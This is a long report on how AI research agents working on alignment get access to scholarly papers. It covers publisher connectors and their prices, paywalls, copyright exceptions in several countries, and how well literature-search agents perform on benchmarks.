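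The moderators make the better case that something had to change, since volunteers can't keep up with submissions that double every two years. The critics are right that the limit is easy to evade, but it only restricts people who would otherwise submit more than two papers in a month or whose rejected papers use up their allowance. Because teams can split submissions among their members, the limit mainly affects prolific people who work alone. It will hardly affect an independent alignment researcher who finishes a paper every few months.

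The limit might greatly affect a group running AARs, because three people could submit at most six papers a month between them, however many the agents wrote. The group could combine several results in one paper, which would make each result harder to find by title or abstract, or publish the remaining results on a blog or in a code repository. The limit could push agents' research towards the places with the poorest records. It could also keep weak papers out of the search results that other agents have to sort through. Both effects are predictions, since there are only two months of experience with the limit so far.

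### A journal for alignment

A group of researchers has planned a journal to address the scattering. *An alignment journal features and policies* says that no existing venue suits the field well, because traditional journals are slow, conferences favour short-term performance gains, and forums review only the most popular posts in depth. The journal would give each article a DOI, use standard identifiers for authors, and publish web pages under CC BY, a licence that allows reuse with credit. At launch it would favour conceptual and theoretical work, according to *An alignment journal coming soon*. This is the kind of work that arXiv's 2025 rule is most likely to affect, but acceptance after peer review should satisfy the rule if arXiv recognises the journal.

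The founders also plan to publish a "reviewer abstract" with each paper, in which a reviewer describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. An agent could use this to judge a new paper before anyone has cited it. Reviewers would receive roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, plus a bonus for meeting the four-week deadline. At those rates, the journal could cover only a small part of what appears on the forums.

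## How an agent gets the full text of a paper, and where it is refused

The paywalled papers that alignment researchers are most likely to need come from fields such as psychology and safety engineering. An agent can usually find one of these papers in seconds, because journals supply index records that forum posts lack, but getting the full text is harder. If the agent can't find a free copy, it generally needs a subscription or licence that allows use by AI tools, and an ordinary university subscription may not allow that.

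Suppose an AAR is studying why people come to trust a flattering chatbot. To reuse a questionnaire from an article in a Wiley psychology journal, it needs the exact wording of the questions.

### Searching for the paper

Many search services now offer agents a connector built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data. *What If Claude or ChatGPT Could Search Academic Databases For You* (Tay, 2026) describes how Claude can search the academic service Consensus, take the top three papers, and then use Scite to count the later papers that support or dispute each one.

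The search gives the agent a title, authors, a DOI and usually an abstract. The abstract may name the questionnaire and report the main result, but it won't list the questions. A bigger index doesn't necessarily give the agent more full texts. Scite's connector covers more than 250 million articles, chapters, preprints and datasets, but at launch it gave access only to open-access articles, according to Gilbane's *Research Solutions Launches Scite MCP, Connecting ChatGPT, Claude, Other AI Tools* (2026).

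Consensus also limits searches through its connector to 1,000 a month, with 20 papers per search. Tay expects that to be plenty for normal use but perhaps not enough for a systematic review. Five AARs that each ran ten searches a day would reach the limit in 20 days.

An agent that relies on memory instead of searching may invent a DOI that does not resolve. Third Iron's *LibKey MCP* describes a connector with built-in instructions on when to suspect an invented DOI. The connector also supplies links and retraction notices, but only to organisations, not to individual researchers.

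### Looking for a free copy

Next, the agent can send the DOI to Unpaywall, a free service that tracks legal copies of papers. If Unpaywall lists a copy, it returns a link, the version type and, where available, the licence. The copy may be the published article, the accepted manuscript or an earlier draft.

If Unpaywall finds nothing, a free copy may still exist. The University of Delaware Library's *Find an open access copy* recommends searching repositories directly, because Google Scholar may not yet list recent deposits. Its list includes PubMed Central for biomedicine, SSRN for social science and RePEc for economics. An agent can search all of these in a few minutes, but it has to check that it has found the right paper, since a draft may have a different title.

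A free copy can also be incomplete or out of date. Authors often put questionnaires in a supplementary file, which may be on the journal's website but not in the repository. An early draft may contain questions that the authors later reworded.

The library also suggests writing to the author, since most publishers let authors share their own work. An agent could draft the email, but a reply might take days or never come. Days are a long wait for an agent whose training runs take half an hour, although it can work on something else in the meantime.

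### At the publisher's website

If the agent finds no free copy, it follows the DOI to Wiley's website. Publishers usually recognise a university's readers by their IP address or a login through the university. An agent running in a commercial data centre normally has neither, so it gets the abstract, a login form and an option to buy the article. A careless agent could mistake this page for the article and cite the study without having read its methods.

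The site may also refuse the agent before showing it anything. Many websites have a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors may fetch, and well-behaved software follows it voluntarily. Some sites also block suspected bots or make visitors prove they are human.

Sites block bots to protect sales and to avoid being overloaded. The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), an index that is free to readers, had 419% more traffic in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier. The newsletter PubTech Radar quotes this figure from DOAJ's account of scraper bots, which copy websites in bulk. A site that blocks these bots may also block an agent fetching a single free article.

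It is unclear how many journal websites block agents. PubTech Radar also reports that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites block at least one crawler that collects training data. But journals may behave differently, and a site can block those crawlers while allowing software that fetches one page for a user, so the figure doesn't measure how often an AAR would be refused a paper.

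Agents that have access to a paper may still face a usage limit. Publishers watch for rapid downloading and may suspend access for a whole university if one account downloads too many articles. This could stop an agent that is collecting hundreds of papers, but it wouldn't affect one that needs a single questionnaire.

### Checking a user's access rights

An agent working for someone at a university can check whether that person has access to a paper before trying the website. GetFTR, a service that directs readers to full text, opened its access check to AI tools in January 2026, as UKSG's *GetFTR Enables AI Tools to check access rights for academic content* (2026) reports.

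GetFTR's technical guide, *MCP Service*, describes how an agent can check whether a user has access to papers. The agent sends up to 20 DOIs per request, and can add the user's IP address or a code for their university. For each paper, GetFTR returns whether the user has access and whether the paper is paid or open. It may also return links to the published article and other versions, licence details and any retraction notice. A request fails if the agent lacks a valid key, which GetFTR offers to partners and developers.

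The agent has to check access for each article, because it can vary within a journal. For example, the University of Delaware cancelled its package of Wiley journals from January 2026. Its readers keep access to everything published through 2025, according to the library's *Wiley Journal Access*, but the library has to provide newer articles in other ways.

GetFTR returns a link to the paper, which the user must open on the publisher's site. This suits publishers. Hannah Heckner Swain, who sits on GetFTR's advisory board and works for Silverchair, a company that hosts journals online, told Gardner (2026) in the interview *Partnership in practice* that bringing researchers back to the publisher's site is particularly valuable. She also named revenue as one of publishers' biggest concerns about AI. A person can click the link and log in, but an agent without a login can't get past the paywall.

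### When a colleague can read the paper but the agent may not

If GetFTR confirms that a colleague at the university has access, the colleague can download the article in a minute. But giving it to the agent may break the library's contract with the publisher. These contracts commonly forbid systematic downloading, and some restrict the use of articles with AI tools. The terms vary, so the colleague would have to ask the library. Copyright law may allow the use anyway, depending on the country.

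Wiley sells AI access separately. According to Anthropic's *Using the Scholar Gateway Connector in Claude*, subscribers to Wiley's journals must upgrade their subscription to keep using Wiley's connector after a trial. A university can therefore pay for a journal and still have no approved way for an agent to search it, although some Wiley contracts may still allow a reader to give an AI tool a single PDF. Downes, who writes about education technology, read Wiley's announcement as asking customers to pay once for the AI and again for the content, but was unsure of that reading.

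The colleague could instead read the article and explain the study to the agent in their own words. That might be enough for a simple experimental method, but not for a questionnaire whose exact wording matters. It also takes the colleague's time.

### Licensed connectors from Wiley and other publishers

Wiley launched its AI Gateway in October 2025 for universities, research labs, companies and AI developers. It works with Claude, Perplexity, Mistral's Le Chat and Amazon's cloud marketplace, according to UKSG's *Wiley launches interoperable platform to power scientific discovery* (2025). Once the user signs in with a Wiley account, the AI tool can search Wiley's collection. Anthropic also gives instructions for using the gateway with Claude Code, its tool for running agents, so an AAR could use it without a person typing each question.

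The connector returns passages instead of whole papers. Wiley's documentation from November 2025, *Wiley AI Gateway*, describes a search that compares the meaning of a question with the text of more than 3 million articles from over 1,300 journals. The agent receives the closest passages, without images, graphs or charts. If the service is overloaded, the connection may fail and the agent has to retry a few minutes later.

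The AAR could ask for the wording of the trust questionnaire and might get it if the article's text includes the questions. Passage search works less well when the agent doesn't know what to ask. An agent that asked only how to reduce sycophancy might get Wei and colleagues' remedy but not their warning about the smallest model.

Wiley publishes *Cognitive Science* and *Risk Analysis*, which could help with questions about human judgement and the safety of complex systems. But the gateway covers only some of Wiley's journals, so a particular title may be missing. Wiley planned to add content from Sage and the American Society for Microbiology, but Anthropic describes the trial version as limited to Wiley's own content.

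Wiley doesn't list a subscription price in its documentation and asks customers to contact it. The free trial, which was due to end in January 2026, required an active research role and an institutional affiliation. *Scholar Gateway*, a guide to the connector from the software vendor Obot, also tells users to verify a research affiliation. Independent alignment researchers may therefore be unable to use the connector even if they can afford it.

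Smaller publishers are building similar connectors together. In October 2026 Silverchair began a six-month pilot of Research Bridge, which lets AI assistants use content from several publishers if the user already has the right to read it. *Silverchair launches multi-publisher MCP pilot, expanding access to research from independent publishers* (Hansen, 2026) lists the first members. Most publish medicine, biology or chemistry, which alignment researchers rarely need. The Royal Society is the most likely exception, since its journals also cover animal and human behavior.

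Tay points out in *MCP servers and academic search* that these arrangements appeal to publishers partly because the full text stays on their own servers. Publishers can also license papers for answering questions without licensing them for training. IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, made such a deal with the company Cashmere in September 2026, according to Holst's *Cashmere and IOP Publishing to expand access to trusted physical sciences research* (2026).

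### Elsevier's LeapSpace

Elsevier instead runs LeapSpace, a website where researchers can question AI models that draw on a collection of papers. It opened in January 2026 with more than 18 million full-text articles and books, according to *LeapSpace goes live* (2026). By November it had more than 23 million full-text articles, and AIP Publishing (2026) had agreed to add its physics journals.

Institutions can subscribe to LeapSpace, and individuals can subscribe by the month or year after a seven-day trial, according to *Inquire about LeapSpace today*. The individual option makes LeapSpace the easiest of these services for an independent researcher to buy. Durham University's *Elsevier gets into the AI game* gives the individual price as $32 a month.

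LeapSpace is probably more useful to alignment researchers than the physics and medical deals are. Elsevier publishes *Safety Science* and *Reliability Engineering & System Safety*, where someone writing a safety case might look for methods. Sage, a large social science publisher, has also licensed content to LeapSpace.

But Elsevier presents LeapSpace as a workspace for people. A researcher could ask it questions and pass the answers to an AAR, if the terms allow that, but this again takes the researcher's time. For articles from partner publishers, LeapSpace shows a short passage and links to the publisher's site, where the reader needs a subscription to read the rest.

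### Redpine's payment per use

Redpine, a Swedish company founded in 2024, built its service for agents from the start. An agent sends a question through a connector or a command line, and Redpine returns relevant material from licensed collections. Vestbee, which covers start-ups, reports that Redpine charges per query or per token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) and shares the revenue with the owners of the material. AI companies can pay for what their agents use without subscribing to each journal.

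On 6 October 2026, Redpine announced a deal with six publishers covering more than 20 million papers. Times Higher Education's *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up* (2026) names Sage, the medical publisher BMJ Group and the Chinese research collection Wanfang Data among the six. Redpine must pay the publishers and the authors each time it uses their work.

Sage is the most promising of the three for alignment. It publishes *Psychological Science* and *Human Factors*, a journal about how people work with machines, including when they trust automation too much. Papers from either could well be useful to an AAR studying trust in chatbots. It is unclear whether the deal includes these journals, and Times Higher Education describes Redpine as a clinical AI company, so medical papers may come first.

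Supporters of payment per use argue that it ties a publisher's income to what readers find useful. The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026) makes this case, citing the search company Perplexity, which pays publishers when it uses their licensed content in an answer. The author founded Cashmere, which sells this kind of licensing, so the article is better evidence of how payment per use works than of whether it will succeed.

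### What a 500-paper review would cost

Buying papers one at a time gives a rough upper limit on the cost. Research Solutions, the company behind Scite, sells articles through university libraries for an average of $30, according to its product page *Universities & Colleges*. The table assumes that a team has no subscriptions, finds no free drafts and pays $30 for every closed paper.

| Closed papers in a 500-paper review | Number to buy | Cost |
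|---|---|---|
| One in 66, as in the reference list of Chen and colleagues | 8 | $240 |
| Half, roughly the share for psychology journals | 250 | $7,500 |
| All | 500 | $15,000 |

Even the figure in the first row is probably too high for a typical alignment project, since the one journal article that Chen and colleagues cited also has a free version. The buyer would still have to check whether the terms of sale allow AI use.

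A month of LeapSpace costs about as much as one article and would let the team find out which of the 500 papers matter. The team might still have to buy some of those papers to see the full methods.

Neither The Next Web's *Redpine raises €6.8M led by NordicNinja to build a licensed data API* (2026) nor the other coverage gives Redpine's price per token. If a paper runs to about 10,000 tokens, 500 papers come to 5 million. At $3,000 per million tokens, reading them all through Redpine would cost as much as buying them. At $100 per million, reading all 500 would cost $500, and less if the agent needed only a few passages from each paper.

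A company that runs teams of AARs could probably afford any of these sums, so its main difficulty would be arranging licences with enough publishers. An independent researcher might struggle to pay $7,500 and may not qualify for the services that require an institution.

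## What copyright law allows when machines read papers

Copyright law rarely stops an agent from opening one paper that its user can already read, but it matters much more when software copies thousands of papers. Whether that is legal depends on who makes the copies, for what purpose and in which country. A German university may mine every journal it subscribes to, even if the publisher's contract forbids it. A company in the UK would generally need a licence to do the same.

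### Why mining counts as copying

Software can hardly analyse a paper without copying it, and copyright owners control copying. A mining program typically downloads a PDF, extracts the text, converts it to a standard format and saves it in a database, making another copy at each step. *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the EU's copyright directive, gives conversion to a standard format as an example of an act that may need permission.

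Copyright laws around the world protect the way authors express their findings, but not the facts and methods themselves, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So an agent may reuse the penalty weight of 0.0001 from Irpan and colleagues' paper and explain their method in its own words. The legal difficulty is in extracting such details from thousands of papers.

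Under certain conditions, EU and UK law exempt temporary copies, such as the text a computer holds in memory while it displays a page. But agents often log everything they read, so even an agent that opens a single paper may leave a lasting copy.

### Training, storing and opening

Training a model on papers requires copying them, but the finished model mostly holds patterns learned from the text. Courts have reached different conclusions about whether a model contains copies. In GEMA v. OpenAI, a Munich court took a model's output of song lyrics as evidence that the model had memorised them. In Getty Images v. Stability AI, an English court found no evidence that an image model contained Getty's pictures. The UK Government noted in March 2026 that the English ruling was under appeal.

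A searchable store, like the one behind Wiley's connector, keeps the full text of papers for as long as people use the store, so it clearly contains copies. The passages it returns may also give readers enough of a paper that they don't need the original, which would make the store harder to defend.

Opening one paper to answer one question creates a copy or two. A subscriber has already paid to do this themselves, and the copying is much the same when an agent does it for them. A contract that restricts the use of AI tools is a more likely obstacle than copyright law.

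AARs mostly need to open individual papers, though a group running many AARs could save time by giving them a shared store of papers. Reproduction guides like those in the study by Chen and colleagues raise fewer legal problems than a store, because a guide can explain a method without copying the paper's wording.

### The EU's two exceptions

Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, copy works to mine them for scientific research. The exception doesn't give them access to paywalled papers, because they must already have lawful access to a work, which can come from a subscription, an open-access licence or free availability online.

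A research organisation can be a university, a research institute or another body whose main goal is research. It must either work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research or serve a state-recognised public-interest mission. An institute doesn't qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. Universities may still work with companies and use their technology, which matters because many agents run on commercial models.

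Researchers may keep their copies to verify results, as long as they store them securely. Publishers may protect their servers, for example by checking IP addresses, but only as far as security requires. This limits how strictly a publisher can respond when a university downloads thousands of articles. Under Article 7, any contract term that contradicts Article 3 is unenforceable.

Article 4 covers everyone else, including commercial companies. It also requires lawful access, but it lets copyright owners opt out. For material publicly available online, the opt-out must be machine-readable, and the directive mentions metadata and a website's terms and conditions as ways to do this. For other material, a contract can be enough. Article 7 doesn't stop contracts from overriding Article 4, so a publisher can forbid mining in a company's subscription agreement.

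The directive defines mining broadly, as automated analysis that generates information. An agent that reads a paper to answer a question seems to fit this definition. It is less certain that model training does. The UK Government reports that people have interpreted both exceptions to include training, but that several points were still unclear and a national court had referred questions to the EU's highest court. The exceptions cover only copying and extraction, so a university that built a store of papers under Article 3 couldn't put their text online for everyone.

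### The UK's exception for non-commercial research

Section 29A of the UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. They must acknowledge the source where practical. Companies and universities can both use the exception, but only for non-commercial projects.

The University of Sheffield's library guide *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* interprets the non-commercial requirement strictly, excluding any purpose that is directly or indirectly profit-making. It also warns researchers not to share the copies they mine, though they can normally publish their findings and analysis code. Under section 29A, giving a copy to anyone else without the copyright owner's permission infringes copyright. If an AI agent sends a paper's text to a model on another company's servers, a publisher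 might argue that the researcher has transferred a copy, and the section doesn't mention outside computing services.

For a single paper, researchers can also rely on section 29 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, which permits "fair dealing" for non-commercial research. Contract terms can't take away either permission. Section 29A has its own rule against such terms, and *The Copyright and Rights in Performances (Research, Education, Libraries and Archives) Regulations* (2014) added a similar one to section 29.

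In December 2024 the UK government proposed a broader exception, much like the EU's Article 4, that would have let companies mine copyrighted works for profit unless rights holders opted out. Its consultation drew 11,520 responses. Most respondents, many of them from the creative industries, rejected the proposal. In March 2026 the government said it no longer preferred this option and would gather more evidence before changing the law.

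Section 29A remains the main UK rule for mining. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that the government's report does not settle whether or how training on copyright works infringes copyright. The report is clearer about retrieval. If a system in the UK downloads copies of protected papers to answer questions, its operator needs a licence or an exception.

### Fair use in the United States

US copyright law has no specific exception for mining. A person accused of infringement can argue that the copying was fair use, and a court then weighs four factors:

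- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work
- the nature of the work
- how much of the work the person copied
- the effect on the market for the work

Research papers are largely factual, which favours the person copying them. But mining usually requires the whole paper, which counts against that person.

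Two California judges ruled on AI training in June 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* describes how the judge in Bartz v. Anthropic treated training on books separately from Anthropic's central library of pirated copies. The judge held that the training was fair use but that keeping the pirated library was not, and Anthropic later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. In Kadrey v. Meta, the judge ruled for Meta, largely because the authors had produced too little evidence of harm to their market, but thought that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases.

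In September 2026 a US appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, an AI start-up. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first US appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions, which were free to use. But to train it, contractors wrote about 25,000 memos and based many of the questions in them on headnotes, the short summaries that editors write for Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw.

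Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose and meant to compete directly with Westlaw. ROSS advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

An AAR is in a better position than ROSS because it uses papers to design experiments, which don't replace journals. The court also stressed that the case didn't involve generative AI. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect the court's reasoning to come up almost immediately in other AI cases.

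The same court had been more favourable in April 2026 to UpCodes, a company that publishes building codes online. ASTM, a non-profit that develops technical standards, wanted an order to stop UpCodes from publishing standards that had become part of the law. Stanford University's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc* explains that the court refused because UpCodes would probably succeed with its fair use defence. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* attributes the result to ASTM's failure to prove that it would lose business. An agent preparing a safety case might benefit from this ruling, but only for standards that are part of the law, and many of the standards that safety engineers buy are not.

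The closest precedent for a company that wants to store journal articles may be American Geophysical Union v. Texaco (1994), in which a scientist at the oil company had photocopied eight articles from a journal to keep for later use. Texaco subscribed to the journal, but the court held that the copying was not fair use. Publishers sold licences for photocopying, so the court counted the unpaid fees as harm. In 2015, however, the same court allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search engine that displayed short extracts. A company's store resembles Google's search engine if it only helps an agent find papers, but looks more like Texaco's files if it supplies full articles to staff.

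As of November 2026, US courts had not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Two pending cases could clarify the law for research papers. Elsevier and other publishers are suing Meta and have asked for the case to be assigned to the judge who decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers ask that their transferred suit against Meta be assigned to Judge* (2026). Elsevier is also among the publishers suing Google over the use of books and articles to build its Gemini models, according to MediaPost's *Hachette, Elsevier Sue Google, Claiming It Used Their Content* (2026).

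Even a clear win for fair use might not help a subscriber whose contract forbids mining. US law has no general equivalent of the EU and UK rules that make such terms unenforceable. US courts often uphold these terms, though they disagree about when federal copyright law overrides a contract. Thomson Reuters also accused ROSS of interfering with a contract, but the appeal dealt only with copyright.

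### Japan's exception

Japan lets both companies and researchers copy works for data analysis if the purpose is not for anyone to enjoy the "thoughts or sentiments expressed in the work" and the copying does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Training a model can meet these conditions.

According to the UK Government's summary of official guidance, the exception has limits that matter for agents. It doesn't cover systems that retrieve protected works and generate similar material from them, datasets sold specifically for analysis, or material that its owner restricts by technical means such as a robots.txt file. A journal publisher could therefore exclude its papers from the exception by blocking crawlers.

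The Japanese exception has no express rule against contrary contract terms. A subscription that forbids mining may bind the subscriber, but this is unsettled.

### Four organisations and 5,000 papers

Suppose four organisations each subscribe to the same 5,000 journal papers on how people come to trust automated advice. Each organisation wants its AARs to read the papers, build a searchable store of them and train a small model on the text. None of the papers has an open licence, and every subscription contract forbids mining and the use of AI tools. In the table, each organisation makes its copies in its own country.

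| Organisation | Have an agent open one paper | Build a store for its own agents | Train a small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group in Germany | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, for non-commercial research | Yes, for non-commercial research | Probably, if it keeps the model for such research |
| US nonprofit | Probably fair use, but a breach of contract | Possibly fair use, but a breach of contract | Probably fair use, but a breach of contract |
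| Frontier AI company in the US | Uncertain, and a breach of contract | Doubtful, and a breach of contract | Uncertain, and a breach of contract |

The German group has the clearest rights. It is a research organisation with lawful access, so Article 3 applies to all 5,000 papers and overrides the contract. The group can use a company's model as a tool, but should make sure the company doesn't keep the papers or train its own models on them. If the publisher's security system stops the download after 200 papers, the group can argue that the block goes further than security requires. Resolving this could take weeks, so a legal right to mine doesn't guarantee quick access.

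The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities and studies ways to make them safe. Research to inform the public and the government looks non-commercial, so section 29A should apply. A joint project with an AI company is riskier because the company might use the results to improve a product. The institute could avoid the question of transferring copies by running its agents on its own computers. If it released the trained model for anyone to use, including companies, the institute would find it harder to show that its sole purpose was non-commercial.

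The US nonprofit has a good fair use argument. The US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that non-commercial research is likely to be fair when the system's output doesn't reproduce parts of the works. This conclusion is influential but doesn't bind the courts. A store that returns long passages would be harder to defend than a model that can't reproduce the papers. The contract is the more immediate problem, because the publisher could cancel the nonprofit's subscription without winning a copyright case.

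A collaboration could get around some of this. The German group could mine the papers itself and send the nonprofit a list of experimental methods, settings and results in its own words. Copyright doesn't protect those facts. The nonprofit still couldn't check them against the full text at scale, but the list would be enough for many alignment projects.

The frontier company has the weakest position. The Bartz ruling supports training on lawfully acquired books, but it didn't concern journal subscriptions that forbid training. Texaco counts against a company that stores articles for its staff, and publishers now sell AI licences, so they can claim lost fees as harm. Using the papers only for safety research might help, especially if the company publishes the results, but a court could still decide that making the company's products safer to sell is a commercial purpose.

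Moving the work abroad wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In the EU, the company would have to rely on Article 4, and the subscription contract could serve as the opt-out. In the UK, it would need a licence unless the project was truly non-commercial. In Japan, it might be able to train a model if the publishers hadn't put technical restrictions on the papers and the contract didn't bind the company. It could also fund a university project in Germany, but Article 3 wouldn't apply if the company controlled the research group and got the results first.

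The law of the country where the copying takes place usually applies. With cloud services, that location can be hard to establish. If the German group's agent runs on a server in Virginia, the copies made there may fall under US law even though the researchers are in Munich. The safest arrangement is to store and process the papers in Germany.

Most of the alignment literature is easier to use than these 5,000 papers, because no subscription contract applies. The same copyright exceptions still matter, but authors who post their work on arXiv or a forum generally want people to use it and have little reason to sue a research group that does.

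### What publishers and libraries want

Publishers argue that they should decide who mines their papers because mining has become a product they can sell. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, supports this view in a brief for the lawsuits against OpenAI, arguing that a robust market for AI training licences already exists, so copying without a licence causes harm that courts should recognise. It also wants courts to weigh the knowing use of pirated material heavily against fair use. A leaked collection of papers could also undercut publishers' subscriptions.

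The argument about lost fees is partly circular, because a publisher can lose licence income only if the law requires a licence. If every possible fee counted as harm, owners could defeat almost any fair use claim by offering to sell permission. The Texaco court accepted the argument only for markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. AI licensing increasingly fits that description, so the argument is stronger than it was a few years ago.

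Research libraries generally object to paying again for software to analyse articles that they already pay for people to read. Without a copyright exception, a project that covers 20 publishers might also need 20 permissions, each with different terms. EU lawmakers largely agreed with the libraries. They warned in the directive that licences could exclude mining and that legal uncertainty could hold back European research. They concluded that an exception for research organisations would do publishers minimal harm, and that member states should not provide compensation.

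Library groups have also opposed a narrow reading of fair use. The American Library Association joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in a brief supporting ROSS (listed on ChatGPT Is Eating the World's case page, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision for its treatment of the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect an idea's wording when there are very few ways to express it. Science depends on such wording, because there may be only a few clear ways to state a result or define a variable.

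Researchers don't always side with their publishers. *Researchers don’t want any settlement between Meta and Elsevier* (Hochstrasser, 2026) reports opposition to a deal that could let Meta train on Elsevier's licensed content. Journals seldom pay scientists for their articles, so most authors have little reason to support tighter control for the sake of publishers' licence income.

The libraries have the better argument when it comes to alignment research at universities and public institutes. These groups use papers to design and check experiments, and their output is unlikely to reduce a journal's subscriptions. The publishers have a much stronger case against a company that sells answers drawn from their articles, because a customer who gets a good enough answer may never pay for the original.

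## How literature-grounded agents work and how much full text helps them

Full text helps an agent most when the agent needs a detail missing from the abstract, such as a training setting or a failed test, and much less when it is looking for papers with useful ideas. Few experiments have measured either effect, and only one seems to have compared the same agents with and without a university's subscriptions. In that test, on a weather pattern, one agent found about twice as many relevant articles after logging in, and another found five times as many.

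### From a question to a checked answer

The AAR that has to remove sycophancy from a small model begins by turning the problem into search queries. A search for "sycophancy" finds papers that use that word, but a psychologist may have called the same behavior flattery or ingratiation, so the agent needs several versions of the query. Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism*, give an example from research on a social amoeba. Their system ranked the right article 39th for a query about the gene DetA, because the article calls the gene DET1. When they added DET1 to the query, the article ranked first.

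The search engine then retrieves candidates. A keyword search looks for papers that share words with the query. An embedding search converts the query and each paper into lists of numbers and picks the papers whose numbers are closest, so it can match similar meanings in different words. Many systems run both and combine the results. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, a paper gets 1/(60 + rank) points from each list. A paper that ranks tenth in both lists gets 2/70, or about 0.029. It places above a paper that ranks first in one list and 50th in the other, which gets about 0.025.

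Next, a slower model compares each candidate with the query and reorders the list. One agent tested in *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collects up to 60 papers over several rounds of searching, then uses each paper's title and abstract to score how much its ideas could help, from 0 to 10. Reordering can also make the results worse. In the amoeba tests, a small general-purpose ranking model moved one correct article from second place to 60th. It ranked that article below one about the same parts of the cell that didn't deal with the protein in question.

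The agent then reads the most promising papers, usually as short passages cut from the full text. Among the machine-learning and language-processing papers in *LitSearch* (2024), the title and abstract average 134 words and the full text averages 6,041, so an agent with only the title and abstract sees about 2% of the paper.

An agent can also follow citation links, which may lead to papers that share no vocabulary with the query. PaperQA2, a research agent from 2024, has a tool for this, according to *Aviary* (2024).

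Finally, the agent writes its answer and checks each claim against the paper it cites. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) describes a checker that can use both abstracts and full texts. The checker obtained abstracts for 95% of 412 papers but full texts for only 81%, so it could not check claims that depended on the methods sections of the other 19%.

### Recall and citation precision

Most errors a literature-grounded agent can make lower its recall or its citation precision. Recall is the fraction of all relevant papers that the agent finds. Citation precision is the fraction of its citations that support the claims they are cited for.

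Suppose 100 papers are relevant to a question, of which 60 are free and 40 are behind paywalls. If the agent can recognise a relevant paper only from its full text, its recall can't exceed 60%. If it finds 48 of the free papers, its recall is 48%. It might then write a review with 50 citations. If 45 of them support their claims, its citation precision is 90%. A reader who checked the citations would think the review was careful and wouldn't learn that 52 relevant papers were missing.

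In practice the cap is usually higher, because most publishers make abstracts free to read. If the abstracts of 30 closed papers show that they are relevant, the agent could in principle find 90 of the 100, though it still couldn't read the methods of those 30.

### What the main systems could read

Researchers often test these agents on LitQA2, a set of biology questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. PaperQA2, introduced in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), answered 66% correctly, up from 37% for its predecessor. In *AstaBench*, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) list PaperQA2 as having full text for all 199 public questions, while their own index had full text for only 85. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) found the full text of 91 of the source papers in Europe PMC, a free database. PaperQA2 therefore probably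 had access to some papers that are not openly available.

Asai, He and colleagues introduced OpenScholar, which uses only open-access papers, in *OpenScholar* (2024). The journal version, *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval augmented language models* (2026), reports a collection of 45 million papers. On its developers' benchmark, OpenScholar was 5.5% more accurate than PaperQA2, according to Nature Asia's *コンピューターサイエンス* (2026). So a system without closed papers can do well, but the comparison can't show whether closed papers would have helped, because the two systems also differ in models and search methods.

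Bragg and colleagues built AstaBench with standard search tools, partly so that agents using them would compete on skill rather than access to papers. The best systems scored about 85% or more on written answers to computer science questions. When agents had to build a table comparing several papers, the best recovered only about 43% of the content.

Later tests show that results depend heavily on the task. *EMBL AI Librarian* tested GPT-5.4 on LitQA2 questions without the multiple-choice options. *TaxoBench* (2026) tested whether deep research agents, which run many web searches before writing a report, could find the papers that experts had cited on a topic. Kim and colleagues asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had helped or could have helped their projects, then tested whether search systems could find those papers from the original research question.

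| Test | What the agents could read | Free papers only? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 on LitQA2 | Full text for all 199 questions | Probably not | 66% of answers correct |
| OpenScholar on its own benchmark | 45 million papers | Yes | 5.5% more accurate than PaperQA2 |
| Ai2's Paper Finder on LitQA2, in the study by Bragg and colleagues | Full text for 85 questions and abstracts for 114 | No | Found 70% of the source papers |
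| GPT-5.4 with web search, in *EMBL AI Librarian* | The web, for 91 questions with free source papers | In effect, yes | 70% of answers correct, against 18% from memory |
| Deep research agents in *TaxoBench* | The web | Mostly | Best recall 21%, or 25% with newer agents |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in the study by Kim and colleagues | Abstracts of 191,000 computer science papers, mostly from arXiv | Nearly all | 51% of the helpful papers in its top 20 |

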